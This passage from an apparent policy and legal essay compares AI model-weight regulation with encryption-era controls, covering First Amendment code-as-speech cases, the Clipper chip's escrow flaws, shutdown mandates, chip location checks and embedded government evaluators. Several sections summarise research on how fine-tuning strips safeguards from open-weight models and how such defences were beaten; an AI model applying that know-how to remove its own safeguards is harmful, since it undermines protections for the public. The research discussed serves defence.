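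In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority relied on evidence that cryptographers explain their ideas to each other in source code, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it cared only about what the code did. The judges answered that source code can't run a computer until someone compiles it, and that speech doesn't lose its protection because it is also useful. Bernstein's program, Snuffle, suited this argument well because he had left out the hash function, so the code couldn't encrypt anything as it stood. The judges kept their ruling narrow, writing, "We do not hold that all software is expressive", and gave no opinion on object code.

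Judge T. G. Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes communicate in source code, but thought nearly everyone else wanted it as a tool for keeping messages secret, so exporting it was closer to conduct than speech.

The panel's decision is no longer precedent because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it on 30 September 1999, when a majority of the court's judges voted to have a larger bench rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Bernstein amended his complaint in January 2002 to challenge the new rules too, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, but no appeals court ever ruled on them.

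Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials said he could freely export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but might need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit judges held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. They added that national security can outweigh this protection, and that courts should consider what code does when deciding how far the government may regulate it. They didn't strike down the export rules. The government had just changed them, so the judges sent the case back to the lower court to review the new version.

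In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), a copyright case, film studios sued Eric Corley, whose hacker magazine had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit, in New York, agreed that code is speech if it conveys information to a human reader, but it upheld an order to take the program down. The law targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, regardless of what a programmer might learn from reading it. The judges compared this to a ban on skeleton keys that applies even to keys with a slogan on them. They also distinguished programs from recipes, because a recipe has no effect until a cook understands it and acts on it, while a program can run with a click.

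Under these decisions, code can be speech, but the government can still restrict it for what it does. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) reads Bernstein as establishing only that something can be speech even though it is code.

### The gun files

No US court has yet decided whether publishing weights is protected speech. The closest recent case concerns files for 3D-printed guns. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone who isn't a licensed gun manufacturer, and that the company Defense Distributed sued. In February 2026, the company lost its appeal to the Third Circuit in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) explains that the judges accepted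 that code can be protected, but found that the company had not presented enough facts to show that its own code was expressive.

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In an August petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) argued that the appeals courts now disagree about whether communicative code is protected for that reason alone or must also show other signs of expressiveness. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a developer who wanted to publish weights would have to show that people use them to communicate. That could be harder than it was for Defense Distributed, since a designer can open a gun file and see the shape of the part.

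Other cases have dealt with other parts of AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida was "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output was speech, according to *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?*, an unsigned summary of the order. LawAI reports that in March 2026 another judge refused to block a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data, but warned that xAI, which had sued, might still win. The lawsuit over the June 2026 order on Anthropic concerned hosted models and ended without a ruling.

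### The argument against protecting weights

Rozenshtein wrote in answer to civil society groups and academics who had warned the NTIA that export controls on weights might violate the First Amendment. His argument runs as follows:

1. The First Amendment covers code when people use it to express ideas to each other.
2. People use weights to make a computer perform inference, and rarely to tell each other anything.
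3. Nobody can read weights, not even a skilled engineer.
4. In both respects weights resemble object code, which courts have been reluctant to treat as speech.
5. A law against distributing weights is therefore not, in general, a law against speech.

To support the first premise, he quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr on padlocks. The best way to teach someone how a new padlock works is to give them one to take apart, but this doesn't make the padlock speech. Otherwise every object would be speech about itself. Kerr's example is a good argument against the claim that weights must be speech because an expert could learn something from them.

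Rozenshtein also says that code is protected only when its expressive function outweighs its practical one. This test is stricter than the standards in the cases he discusses. The trial judge in Junger reasoned similarly, and the Sixth Circuit reversed the decision. In the appeals court's view, useful code can still be protected, though its usefulness affects how much regulation the Constitution allows. A test based on what most people do with code is also closer to Judge Nelson's dissent in Bernstein than to the majority opinion.

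The second premise is nevertheless a fair description of how people use large models. A company that downloads Kimi K3 wants it to write software or answer customers' questions, and Moonshot is not trying to communicate anything to the company through the model's 2.8 trillion weights. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) classifies sharing weights as conduct for the same reason.

For the third premise, Rozenshtein shows the source code of a toy model next to a list of weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but the weights are just a block of numbers with no visible meaning. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein add that nobody writes weights either, since training produces them automatically. They note that leading experts needed months and a lot of computation to begin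 to interpret a medium-sized model.

In Bernstein, the Ninth Circuit declined to decide whether object code is protected speech, because Bernstein's program did not involve any. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) incorrectly says the court found it unprotected. In Corley, the Second Circuit observed that experienced programmers often read object code. Weights probably have a weaker claim to protection than object code, because an individual weight can't be traced back to something a programmer chose to write, as each object code instruction can.

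### Data, curation and the rights of users

Scientists publish data that nobody can read unaided, such as the raw output of a seismograph or a DNA sequencer. If the First Amendment protects such data, it might also protect weights, which are a kind of compressed summary of the training data. Rozenshtein replies that people mainly use weights to run a model, and seldom as a description of anything. This is true of a company's chatbot but less true in a university, where researchers study weights as data.

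Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024) that laws aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models should have to meet strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. He thinks the usual comparison with code confuses algorithms, which are instructions and get only moderate protection from courts, with weights, which are data that encode a huge body of human speech. People choose that speech and decide how much each part should count. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), a case about social media companies, the Supreme Court treated choosing and arranging other people's speech as expression, even when algorithms do it on a vast scale.

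He doesn't think it matters that people can't read weights. Nobody can read the pits on a CD either, but the music is protected, even though music has no literal meaning. A model can also have a point of view. One trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC's, and Chinese regulators audit models to make sure they express approved ideas.

The CD is an imperfect comparison because it always plays the recording its maker chose. A language model responds to the user's request and can argue either side of most questions. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein point out that developers design their models to say countless things that nobody at the company believes or has thought of. But Paradis's argument works well against a law that favours some opinions. His opponents agree that courts would rightly strike down a ban on AI systems that criticise the government.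 A rule against releasing models that can help design a biological weapon is different because it would apply equally to the Fox News model and the MSNBC model.

Mark and Scher conclude almost the opposite. They expect courts to protect training and inference algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not weights. Their division fits the encryption cases better, because the judges in those cases asked what people use to communicate with each other. It also fits the engineering, because the same program can run a harmless model or a dangerous one, and the difference is in the weights. Paradis suggests that lawmakers could regulate algorithms and harmful outputs instead of weights, but once the weights are public, neither kind of rule would do much to restrain someone running a private copy.

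A model's users also have rights. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold 2026) bases much of its case on the right to receive information, which lets Americans hear ideas from any source and judge them for themselves. The paper is about AI outputs, but a ban on publishing weights could also cut people off from outputs. Rozenshtein partly agrees. He says the government could not ban the sale of a video game even if the game's object code isn't speech, but he responds that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights.

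That answer was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. A law firm may be unwilling to send confidential files to a provider, and in June 2026 one letter from the Commerce Department led to the shutdown of two hosted models for everyone. Still, a right to use capable AI doesn't obviously include a right to the weights of every model. Such a right would be a much stronger argument against banning all open releases than against withholding a few dangerous models.

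### From training code to a weights file

The source code for training a model is the easiest case. Engineers write it, read it and argue over it, much as cryptographers do with the source code of ciphers. A court that followed Junger would treat it as protected speech, although officials could still argue that a particular training program was too dangerous to release.

A large weights file released for people to run is at the other end. The developer's announcement and technical report are speech, but the file is mainly a working component. Rozenshtein allows a rare exception when someone posts weights to protest AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to silencing the protest.

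Now suppose that a paper prints the weights of a tiny network. The network below takes two inputs, *x* and *y*, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. The function *s* gives 1 for a positive number and 0 otherwise:

*a* = *s*(*x* + *y* − 0.5)

*b* = *s*(*x* + *y* − 1.5)

output = *s*(*a* − *b* − 0.5)

The network has nine weights. Those in the first line (1, 1 and −0.5) detect whether at least one input is 1; those in the second (1, 1 and −1.5) detect whether both are; and those in the third (1, −1 and −0.5) subtract the second result from the first. A reader can see what these weights do, so they explain an idea, and requiring a licence to publish the paper would be as objectionable as requiring one for a page of equations. Weights can therefore be speech, but Kimi K3 has far too many for anyone to read in this way.

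The hardest case is interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained model compute. The finished study is plainly speech, but scientists can't carry it out without the weights. The Supreme Court held in Zemel v. Rusk (1965), a case about travel to Cuba, that the right to publish doesn't include an unlimited right to gather information, so scientists have a weak claim to a company's secret weights. Their claim is better if they already have a model and want to send it to colleagues to check a result, because the Ninth Circuit valued source code partly for letting other cryptographers compile and test it. A law could allow for this by letting researchers exchange weights under security conditions, without having to allow release to everybody.

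### Levels of scrutiny

If a court found that publishing weights is at least partly speech, it would next have to choose how strictly to examine the law. American courts use three main standards.

| Standard | When a court would use it | What the government must show | Effect on a licence to publish weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Publishing weights is conduct, like selling a machine | A reasonable connection to a legitimate aim | Almost any genuine safety rule would pass |
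| Intermediate scrutiny | Weights are partly speech, but the law is aimed at what they do | A substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and a burden on speech not much greater than necessary | Officials would need evidence of real harm and a test that picks out dangerous models |
| Strict scrutiny | The law is aimed at what a model expresses, or weights are pure speech | A compelling interest and the least restrictive means | Officials would also have to show that milder measures, such as release to vetted users, would not work |

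If weights get any protection, courts would most likely apply intermediate scrutiny to a safety law, because the Second Circuit did so in the DeCSS case. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein applied that test to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor later vetoed. It would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain catastrophic abilities or to take precautions that would probably have ruled out open release. They thought the bill would survive intermediate scrutiny because preventing mass casualties is a substantial interest and the bill was aimed at dangerous abilities. They expected a version of it to fail if officials rejected every certificate without reading it, or deliberately set a standard that no developer could meet.

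The test still requires evidence. Quoting the Supreme Court, the Sixth Circuit wrote that the harms must be "real, not merely conjectural" and that the regulation must actually reduce them. A licence requirement for every model above 10²⁶ operations would cover many harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, so it would be harder to defend than one based on how each model performed in safety tests. A developer could also argue that stopping an American release does no good when Kimi K3 is just as capable. That argument might not succeed, since DeCSS was already all over the internet when the trial judge ordered Corley to take it down, and the Second Circuit still upheld the order.

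DeCSS performed an act by unlocking discs, but a language model that helps someone grow a virus does so by explaining how, which raises a problem that the DVD case didn't. If that explanation is speech, a law that restricts the model's release because of it begins to look like a law about content and could face strict scrutiny. Salib and his co-authors avoid this result by arguing that a model's outputs are generally not protected human expression. The problem is smaller for a model that breaks into computers on its own, because it acts as well as explains.

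Strict scrutiny would make a licensing law much harder to defend, though not impossible. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding test to a ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice, and upheld the ban. Paradis himself says that courts have not always struck down national security laws under strict scrutiny.

### Licensing and its procedures

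A law can fail because of its procedures even if the government has a good enough reason for it. A licence requirement for speech is a prior restraint, which means the government stops publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume such restraints are unconstitutional. Bernstein won before the panel on this ground, and the judges never decided which level of scrutiny applied to the export rules.

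They used a test from Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film censorship case. Under it, officials must decide within a short, fixed time, and a court must be able to review the decision quickly. The censor must also go to court and prove that the film should be banned, although judges disagree about whether this last condition applies to every kind of licence.

The encryption rules failed badly. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline. Exporters who were refused could appeal within the department but not to a court, and the department had to answer only "within a reasonable time". Officials could refuse any export they considered inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which barely limited their discretion.

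These requirements apply only to rules with a close connection to expression. A city can make a newspaper get a building permit for its printing plant without meeting the Freedman conditions. If publishing weights is mere conduct, the government may treat it the same way. Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme for model releases would probably survive even if weights are speech, provided it has proper procedures. By contrast, they say the government could justify a flat ban on publishing research only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

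The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Anthropic had few of these protections. It had no end date and no published standard, and Lutnick could change the list of approved users at will. If a similar order barred a developer from publishing weights, and a court held that weights are speech, the order would probably fail for the same reasons as the encryption rules.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), Vagle argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should have First Amendment protections either way. Judging by *Freedman* and *Bernstein*, that would mean a written list of the abilities that can block a release, a deadline for testing, and a quick hearing before a judge. The review agency that Rasser proposed after the June order would have some of the same features, including time limits and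 court oversight.

The deadline would be the hardest part to design. If a film censor misses a deadline, a court can still stop later showings, but nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them. The law would therefore need to let officials ask a judge for more time before the deadline passes, with evidence that the model is dangerous. Some of that evidence would be classified, which would make it harder for the developer to rebut. Developers would also lose time to competitors while they waited.

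A legislature that left out these protections would be relying on courts never to treat weights as speech. In Bernstein, the government asked the judges to strike down only the rules on source code and keep those on devices and technical know-how. The judges refused because the regulations were so intertwined that keeping some of them would have meant rewriting the text line by line.

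## Key escrow and mandated AI safety mechanisms

Governments can also let companies sell or publish a product only if they build in certain features, as US officials tried to do with key escrow. For AI, legislators have proposed shutdown switches, safeguards against misuse, chips that report their location, and government testers inside companies. Opponents have compared some of these ideas with the Clipper chip.

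### Why the Clipper chip failed

The Clipper chip encrypted telephone calls with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. The manufacturer gave each chip a serial number and a permanent key *U*, made from two parts:

*U* = *U*₁ ⊕ *U*₂

The symbol ⊕ means comparing the parts bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ, so neither part reveals anything on its own. One part went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to an office of the Treasury. For each call the two phones agreed on a fresh key *S*. Each chip then sent a 128-bit block containing its serial number, a 16-bit checksum and *S* encrypted under *U*. The chip encrypted this whole block under a key common to every chip. Agents with legal authority for a wiretap could read the serial number, collect both parts of *U* and recover *S*.

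The first objection was that key escrow created a new target for theft. A spy who obtained both sets of key parts could have decrypted any call on any Clipper phone, including calls recorded years earlier.

The design was also faulty. To stop people from using Skipjack without giving the authorities a way in, a receiving chip would not work unless the checksum was right. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, pointed out that a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a program could try random blocks until one passed the check but contained no usable key. On the prototype Blaze tested, this took about 42 minutes on average, which was too slow for an ordinary phone call but fast enough for a message prepared in advance. Officials could have repaired this flaw with a 32-bit checksum, which would have lengthened the search to about five years.

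Escrow gave the buyer no benefit, so a better checksum would not have increased sales. A company may want spare keys to its stored files in case an employee dies or leaves, but nobody needs to recover the key to a finished phone call. Customers could also buy any of hundreds of foreign encryption products without escrow.

Finally, users could remove escrow from software or bypass it. Officials put Skipjack in tamper-resistant hardware and kept the cipher secret because a programmer could have copied it and left out the escrow. But a Clipper owner could still encrypt a message with another program first, so that agents who recovered *S* would find only more ciphertext.

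### Exceptional access and Salt Typhoon

Police and intelligence chiefs in the United States and Britain renewed the demand about twenty years later, when phones and messaging services began encrypting by default. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) argued against any such "exceptional access", whether or not it used stored keys. Its 15 authors included Blaze, Diffie, Landau and Rivest, and many of them had written a similar report on key recovery in 1997. Abelson and colleagues observed that after governments gave up on the earlier mandates, police found other ways to get far more data than before.

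Much of their case concerned changes in engineering since Clipper. Many services now create a new key for each conversation and delete it afterwards, so a thief who breaks in later can't read old messages. A duty to preserve access would require services to give up this protection. It would also add complexity to systems that engineers already struggle to secure, and the access credentials would attract the most capable attackers. A service with users in a hundred countries would also have to decide which governments to give access.

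The Salt Typhoon intrusions later involved such a target. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese state had broken into US telephone and internet companies, at least nine of them by the White House's count. The hackers copied information about court-ordered surveillance, along with other data. The 1994 law had required carriers to have wiretapping systems. Federal cybersecurity officials then advised people at risk to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which the carriers could not read.

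This is good evidence that a foreign intelligence service can exploit a system built for the police. It is weaker evidence about key escrow, because the hackers did not need a store of users' encryption keys, and they also took call records that the companies would have kept without any wiretap law.

### How AI mandates differ from escrow

Escrow gave outsiders access to users' secrets, whereas most AI mandates limit what a provider's own product will do. The difference matters most when the mechanism fails. Stolen Clipper keys would have left users worse off than having no escrow, while bypassing a filter that stops a chatbot from helping someone make a virus leaves the public about as exposed as it would have been without the filter.

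By that standard, chip locks and shutdown switches that an outsider controls come closest to escrow, because a thief could use them against the owner. The table shows where each of the five reasons escrow failed applies.

| Mandate | New target | Design flaws | Buyer gains nothing | Foreign products lack it | Users can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown by the developer | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
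| Safeguards on hosted models | Partly, if providers must keep logs | Yes, but repairable | Partly | Yes | No |
| Safeguards in open weights | No | Yes, and permanent | Mostly | Yes | Yes, at a cost |
| Location checks in chips | Slightly | Possibly | Mostly | Yes, but supply is short | With difficulty |
| Remote locks in chips | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Yes, but supply is short | With difficulty |
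| Government evaluators | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |

The column on foreign products has the most entries, but some matter more than others. A foreign substitute undermines a mandate only if it is good enough and people can get it.

### Shutdown duties

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model it controlled. The final text did not cover copies held by others, so a developer could have complied and still published the weights.

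Providers of hosted models can already do almost everything a shutdown requirement would demand, as Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026 showed. An intruder who gained control of the switch could cause an expensive interruption but could not use it to read customers' data. Customers who depend on the model could lose access to it, which is why the bill told developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

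The bill also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's training run or model. This is closer to escrow because a third party would hold power over the customer's work, although the cloud company owns the machines and can already switch them off.

Newsom objected mainly to the bill's focus on size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies largely on disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that in other states, too, the strictest bills had failed up to June 2026, while modest ones that followed existing industry practice had become law. Escrow mandates had also generally failed, though voters and legislators have since grown more worried about AI.

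### Required safeguards on hosted models

Customers can't delete a hosted model's safeguards, and the provider can repair them centrally, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Correcting the checksum in a Clipper phone, by contrast, would have required replacing the chip.

AI safeguards benefit the public more than they benefit honest users, because they mostly protect other people and their filters sometimes refuse harmless work. That alone would make them a poor selling point, as key escrow was. But AI providers have their own reasons to install safeguards, since they could face lawsuits or lose business if their models helped with an attack. Makers of encryption products had no similar reason to want escrow.

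Foreign supply is a more serious problem, since a criminal whom a hosted model refuses can turn to Kimi K3.

Mandated AI safety mechanisms resemble key escrow much more closely if the law also requires providers to monitor users and keep their conversations. People tell chatbots about their health, their legal troubles and their employers' plans, so the stored records would be worth stealing. Requiring filters without long retention could reduce this danger, but investigators would then find it harder to spot someone who spread a harmful project over many small requests.

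### Howard's objection

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research company Answer.AI, objected to a different part of SB 1047. Howard (2024), in *Politicians can't change math*, argued that a developer can't vouch for a model that others can alter:

1. Releasing a model means giving people a large mathematical function whose numbers they can change.
2. Changing less than 0.1 per cent of the numbers can completely change its behaviour.
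3. A developer has no way to stop people from doing this.
4. Nobody can therefore give an assurance that a released model will never be able to do harm.
5. A law that demands this assurance is in practice a ban on release, and leaves the public dependent on a few companies that sell hosted access.

The bill, as it stood when Howard wrote, would have required developers to certify under penalty of perjury that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. He said the certification had to hold even if someone changed up to 25 per cent of the weights. The bill instead set the limit in computation, so a developer stopped being responsible once someone had retrained the model with more than a quarter of the computation used to train the original. This barely weakens his argument, since most modifications use far less.

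A better defense of the bill is that it never required certainty. It defined "reasonable assurance" as a lower standard, and in August 2024 legislators replaced the assurance requirement with a duty of reasonable care and dropped the perjury clause.

Howard compared the duty to making a microwave manufacturer promise that its ovens would stay harmless after customers had rebuilt a quarter of them. He suggested regulating how people use AI, or making developers responsible only for unaltered models. The comparison is fair about blame, but an altered AI model could endanger far more people than an altered microwave. A law on use can punish a bioterrorist only after the attack has begun, unless the police learn of it in advance. If developers were responsible only for unaltered models, they could meet the duty with safeguards that anyone can remove in an afternoon.

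The argument is weakest at its second step, which concerns behaviour. A model that refuses to explain something may still have learned it, and a small change can then undo the refusal. But an equally small change may not be enough to supply knowledge the model never acquired. Researchers can measure how much effort it takes to restore a missing ability.

### Making removal last

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to make a published model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would do better to start from scratch. The training program repeatedly simulated an attacker's retraining and adjusted the model's starting weights to make that retraining fail. In a small test, this largely prevented a language model from learning to identify a person's gender from text, while it could still learn to identify professions.

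Henderson and colleagues presented the method as one more layer of protection, and their caution was justified. In late 2024 a group led by Xiangyu Qi, which included Henderson, re-examined newer defences of this kind. They found that modest changes to the attack could defeat these defences, and that a weak test could easily make a safeguard look more durable than it was.

Another approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. In the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues screened documents for terms related to biological threats, used a second AI model to check the doubtful ones, and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on what remained. To simulate an attack, they then retrained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood this retraining more than ten times as long as models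 with safeguards added after training, and they performed as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

That much retraining takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 could finish within a day. The experiment therefore shows that the filtered models resist an attacker with modest computing power and a large body of specialist text, but it provides little evidence about whether they would resist a government laboratory. The models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Anthropic's filtering experiment that year had a smaller effect, reducing a model's advantage over guessing by about a third on a test of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction.

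### Modular training

Filtering is awkward for a developer with several kinds of customer. A vaccine laboratory may need the virology that the developer wants to keep from the public, and each combination of subjects requires its own training run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get the same result from one run. Most of them worked at the company AE Studio, and two were at Anthropic.

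They added small modules to each layer of a model, one for every sensitive subject. The layer's output is then

*h*(out) = *E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*)

Here *h* is the layer's input, *E*₁ is the core that every user gets, and *E*₂ to *E*ₙ are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. In the main experiment, virology text passed through both the core and the virology module. It always updated the module's weights but updated the core's only half the time, so specialist knowledge tended to collect in the module. A developer can withhold that knowledge by switching the module off, or by deleting it before publishing the weights.

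The researchers scored each model on a subject by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same performance. In a first test on children's stories, the modular model, with 26 million weights, scored 0.95 on subjects it was supposed to keep, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. On stories about deadlines, one of the withheld subjects, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for filtering. Both scores seem high for a withheld subject, probably because much of each reflects a general grasp of English, which neither method removes.

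The main experiment used models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that represented a company's private code. The modular model roughly matched the filtered ones on both kept and withheld subjects. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions, while the modular method needed only one run, which can in principle produce all 16 combinations of its four modules.

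Modules did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. With only half of the training data labelled by subject, the modular model scored 0.60 on withheld subjects, against 0.85 for filtering. A filter lets unlabelled virology papers into the core, but a module that already specialises in virology seems to absorb much of the knowledge in them. This matters because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

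Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights and found that both filtering and modules removed knowledge more thoroughly in larger models. To test whether the removal would last, they retrained the models on about half a million tokens from each withheld subject. The modular models resisted relearning about as well as the filtered ones, but a method meant to erase knowledge after training lost most of its effect.

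This was a weak attack. One pass over half a million tokens takes less than a minute on an H100, even for the largest model in the study. O'Brien's group had used 600 times as much text. The largest model was also much smaller than current models such as Kimi K3, which uses about 20 times as many weights for each token and stores far more. The researchers ran their two largest sizes only once and did not test how well the separation survives later training stages such as reinforcement learning.

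Some knowledge may be impossible to separate from the rest of what a model knows. Lisp is a distinct subject, but finding a security flaw takes much the same skill as repairing it, and a model that writes good software will have much of that skill. Filtering and modules therefore look more promising for biological weapons than for hacking.

Anthropic cited the modular work in July 2026 as a possible way to make open-weight models safer, and added a note the next day that it had taken part in the research. If the results hold for full-size models, they weaken Howard's claim that people must choose between assurance and wide access. A developer could publish the core and keep the virology module on its own servers. A law could also set a measurable requirement, such as evidence that an ability stays missing after retraining with a stated budget. Howard would still be right that such evidence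 isn't a guarantee, and the law would not bind a foreign developer who included virology in the published model.

### Location checks and locks in chips

The Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips to have location verification before they are exported. The House version gives the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0, according to Legis1. An August 2025 amendment allowed a year and called for "feasible and appropriate" technology (House Rules Committee, 2025). The Senate version would also require exporters to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with, and stronger protections could follow, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. In July 2026, Senate negotiators planned to include the bill in the annual defence act, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA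 ride* (2026).

One way to check a location is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Since nothing travels faster than light, the distance *d* between them can't exceed

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, 300,000 kilometres per second, and *t* is the time for the round trip. If a server in Singapore receives a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. The check is only as good as the protection of the secret key, and a smuggler has the chip in hand for years.

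*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats adding geolocation to chips as a tractable technical problem. It treats enforcement, including tracking shipments and confirming that owners have scrapped old chips, as much harder.

A location check does not let anyone read the owner's data or stop the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says the timing method does not enable government surveillance. It also argues that buyers would benefit, because officials could approve more exports if they could tell where the chips went. The 1997 key-recovery bargain also offered easier exports, but it failed because customers could get good products without key recovery. Chip buyers have fewer alternatives while Huawei's output is so small, so the new bargain has a better chance.

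A remote lock on AI chips would let someone outside the company running a data centre disable it, even if a hospital or an army depended on it. An attacker who stole the means to operate the lock could disable many data centres at once. Foreign governments would have good reason to avoid these chips even if nobody ever used the lock.

In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chips. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that they existed and opposed building them, citing the Clipper chip as a warning. His comparison fits a lock well, but a location check much less. By that December, Nvidia had built optional software that lets data-centre operators verify where their chips are. Legislators who want location checks would help their case by ruling out locks in the same law, since buyers may suspect that the "secondary"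 protections promised for later will include them.

### Government evaluators

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep people in charge of AI research done by AI systems.

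Evaluators, like escrow agents, are outsiders with access to valuable secrets. An evaluator who moved between several companies could leak more than any single employee. But those secrets belong to the developers, and evaluators don't need to store them permanently. They can test a model on the company's own machines without keeping a copy, whereas an escrow agency had to keep every key for as long as anyone might want to decrypt a call.

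Clipper's critics also distrusted the NSA because it had designed the cipher and its job included spying on communications. A similar conflict of interest could arise if an agency that evaluated an AI model's hacking skills also wanted to use them. Having a civilian body in the Commerce Department do the evaluations reduces this problem, though that body may still need classified help from the NSA.

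Two rival bills avoid embedding officials. Hashim and colleagues note that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would both rely on independent organisations to do the testing. The White House has chosen a voluntary version. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan, signed by six companies in September, that is based on internal controls and independent audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors. Private auditors keep government out of the companies' systems, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one whose findings it dislikes.

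The SAFE AI Act's timetable could recreate a problem from the June order on Anthropic. Jacobs promised "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The commerce secretary would get that power almost at once, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. Unless the sponsors change this, the secretary could halt models during those months, before developers had any published standard to meet.

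## Reviewing or restricting research before publication

A government can also act before there is a product to regulate, by reviewing research or ordering researchers to keep it secret. The NSA tried this with academic cryptographers in the late 1970s. In 2026, according to several news reports, it asked the leading AI companies to stop their research on cryptography.

### A symposium and two secrecy orders

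Joseph Meyer's letter of July 1977 named no researchers, but the journal issues it cited contained papers by Martin Hellman of Stanford. Hellman and Whitfield Diffie had published the principles of public-key cryptography a year earlier. The NSA accepted that they had used no secret material but considered their technique classified anyway. "Now it was out in the open," an agency historian wrote in an internal account (quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). Hellman had tried to avoid a conflict by asking the agency which subjects to leave alone, but its staff would not tell him. Such requests are difficult for an agency to answer because a list of sensitive topics shows outsiders where to look.

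Hellman and two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present their work that October. Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, advised that they could legally publish. The rules on classified information did not seem to cover their research, and the arms export law would apply only if a public talk counted as an export. By Hellman's account, Schwartz added that Stanford would defend him but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Schwartz also thought a tenured professor could withstand a long court case better than a student. Hellman therefore gave the talk, with Merkle and Pohlig beside him on stage.

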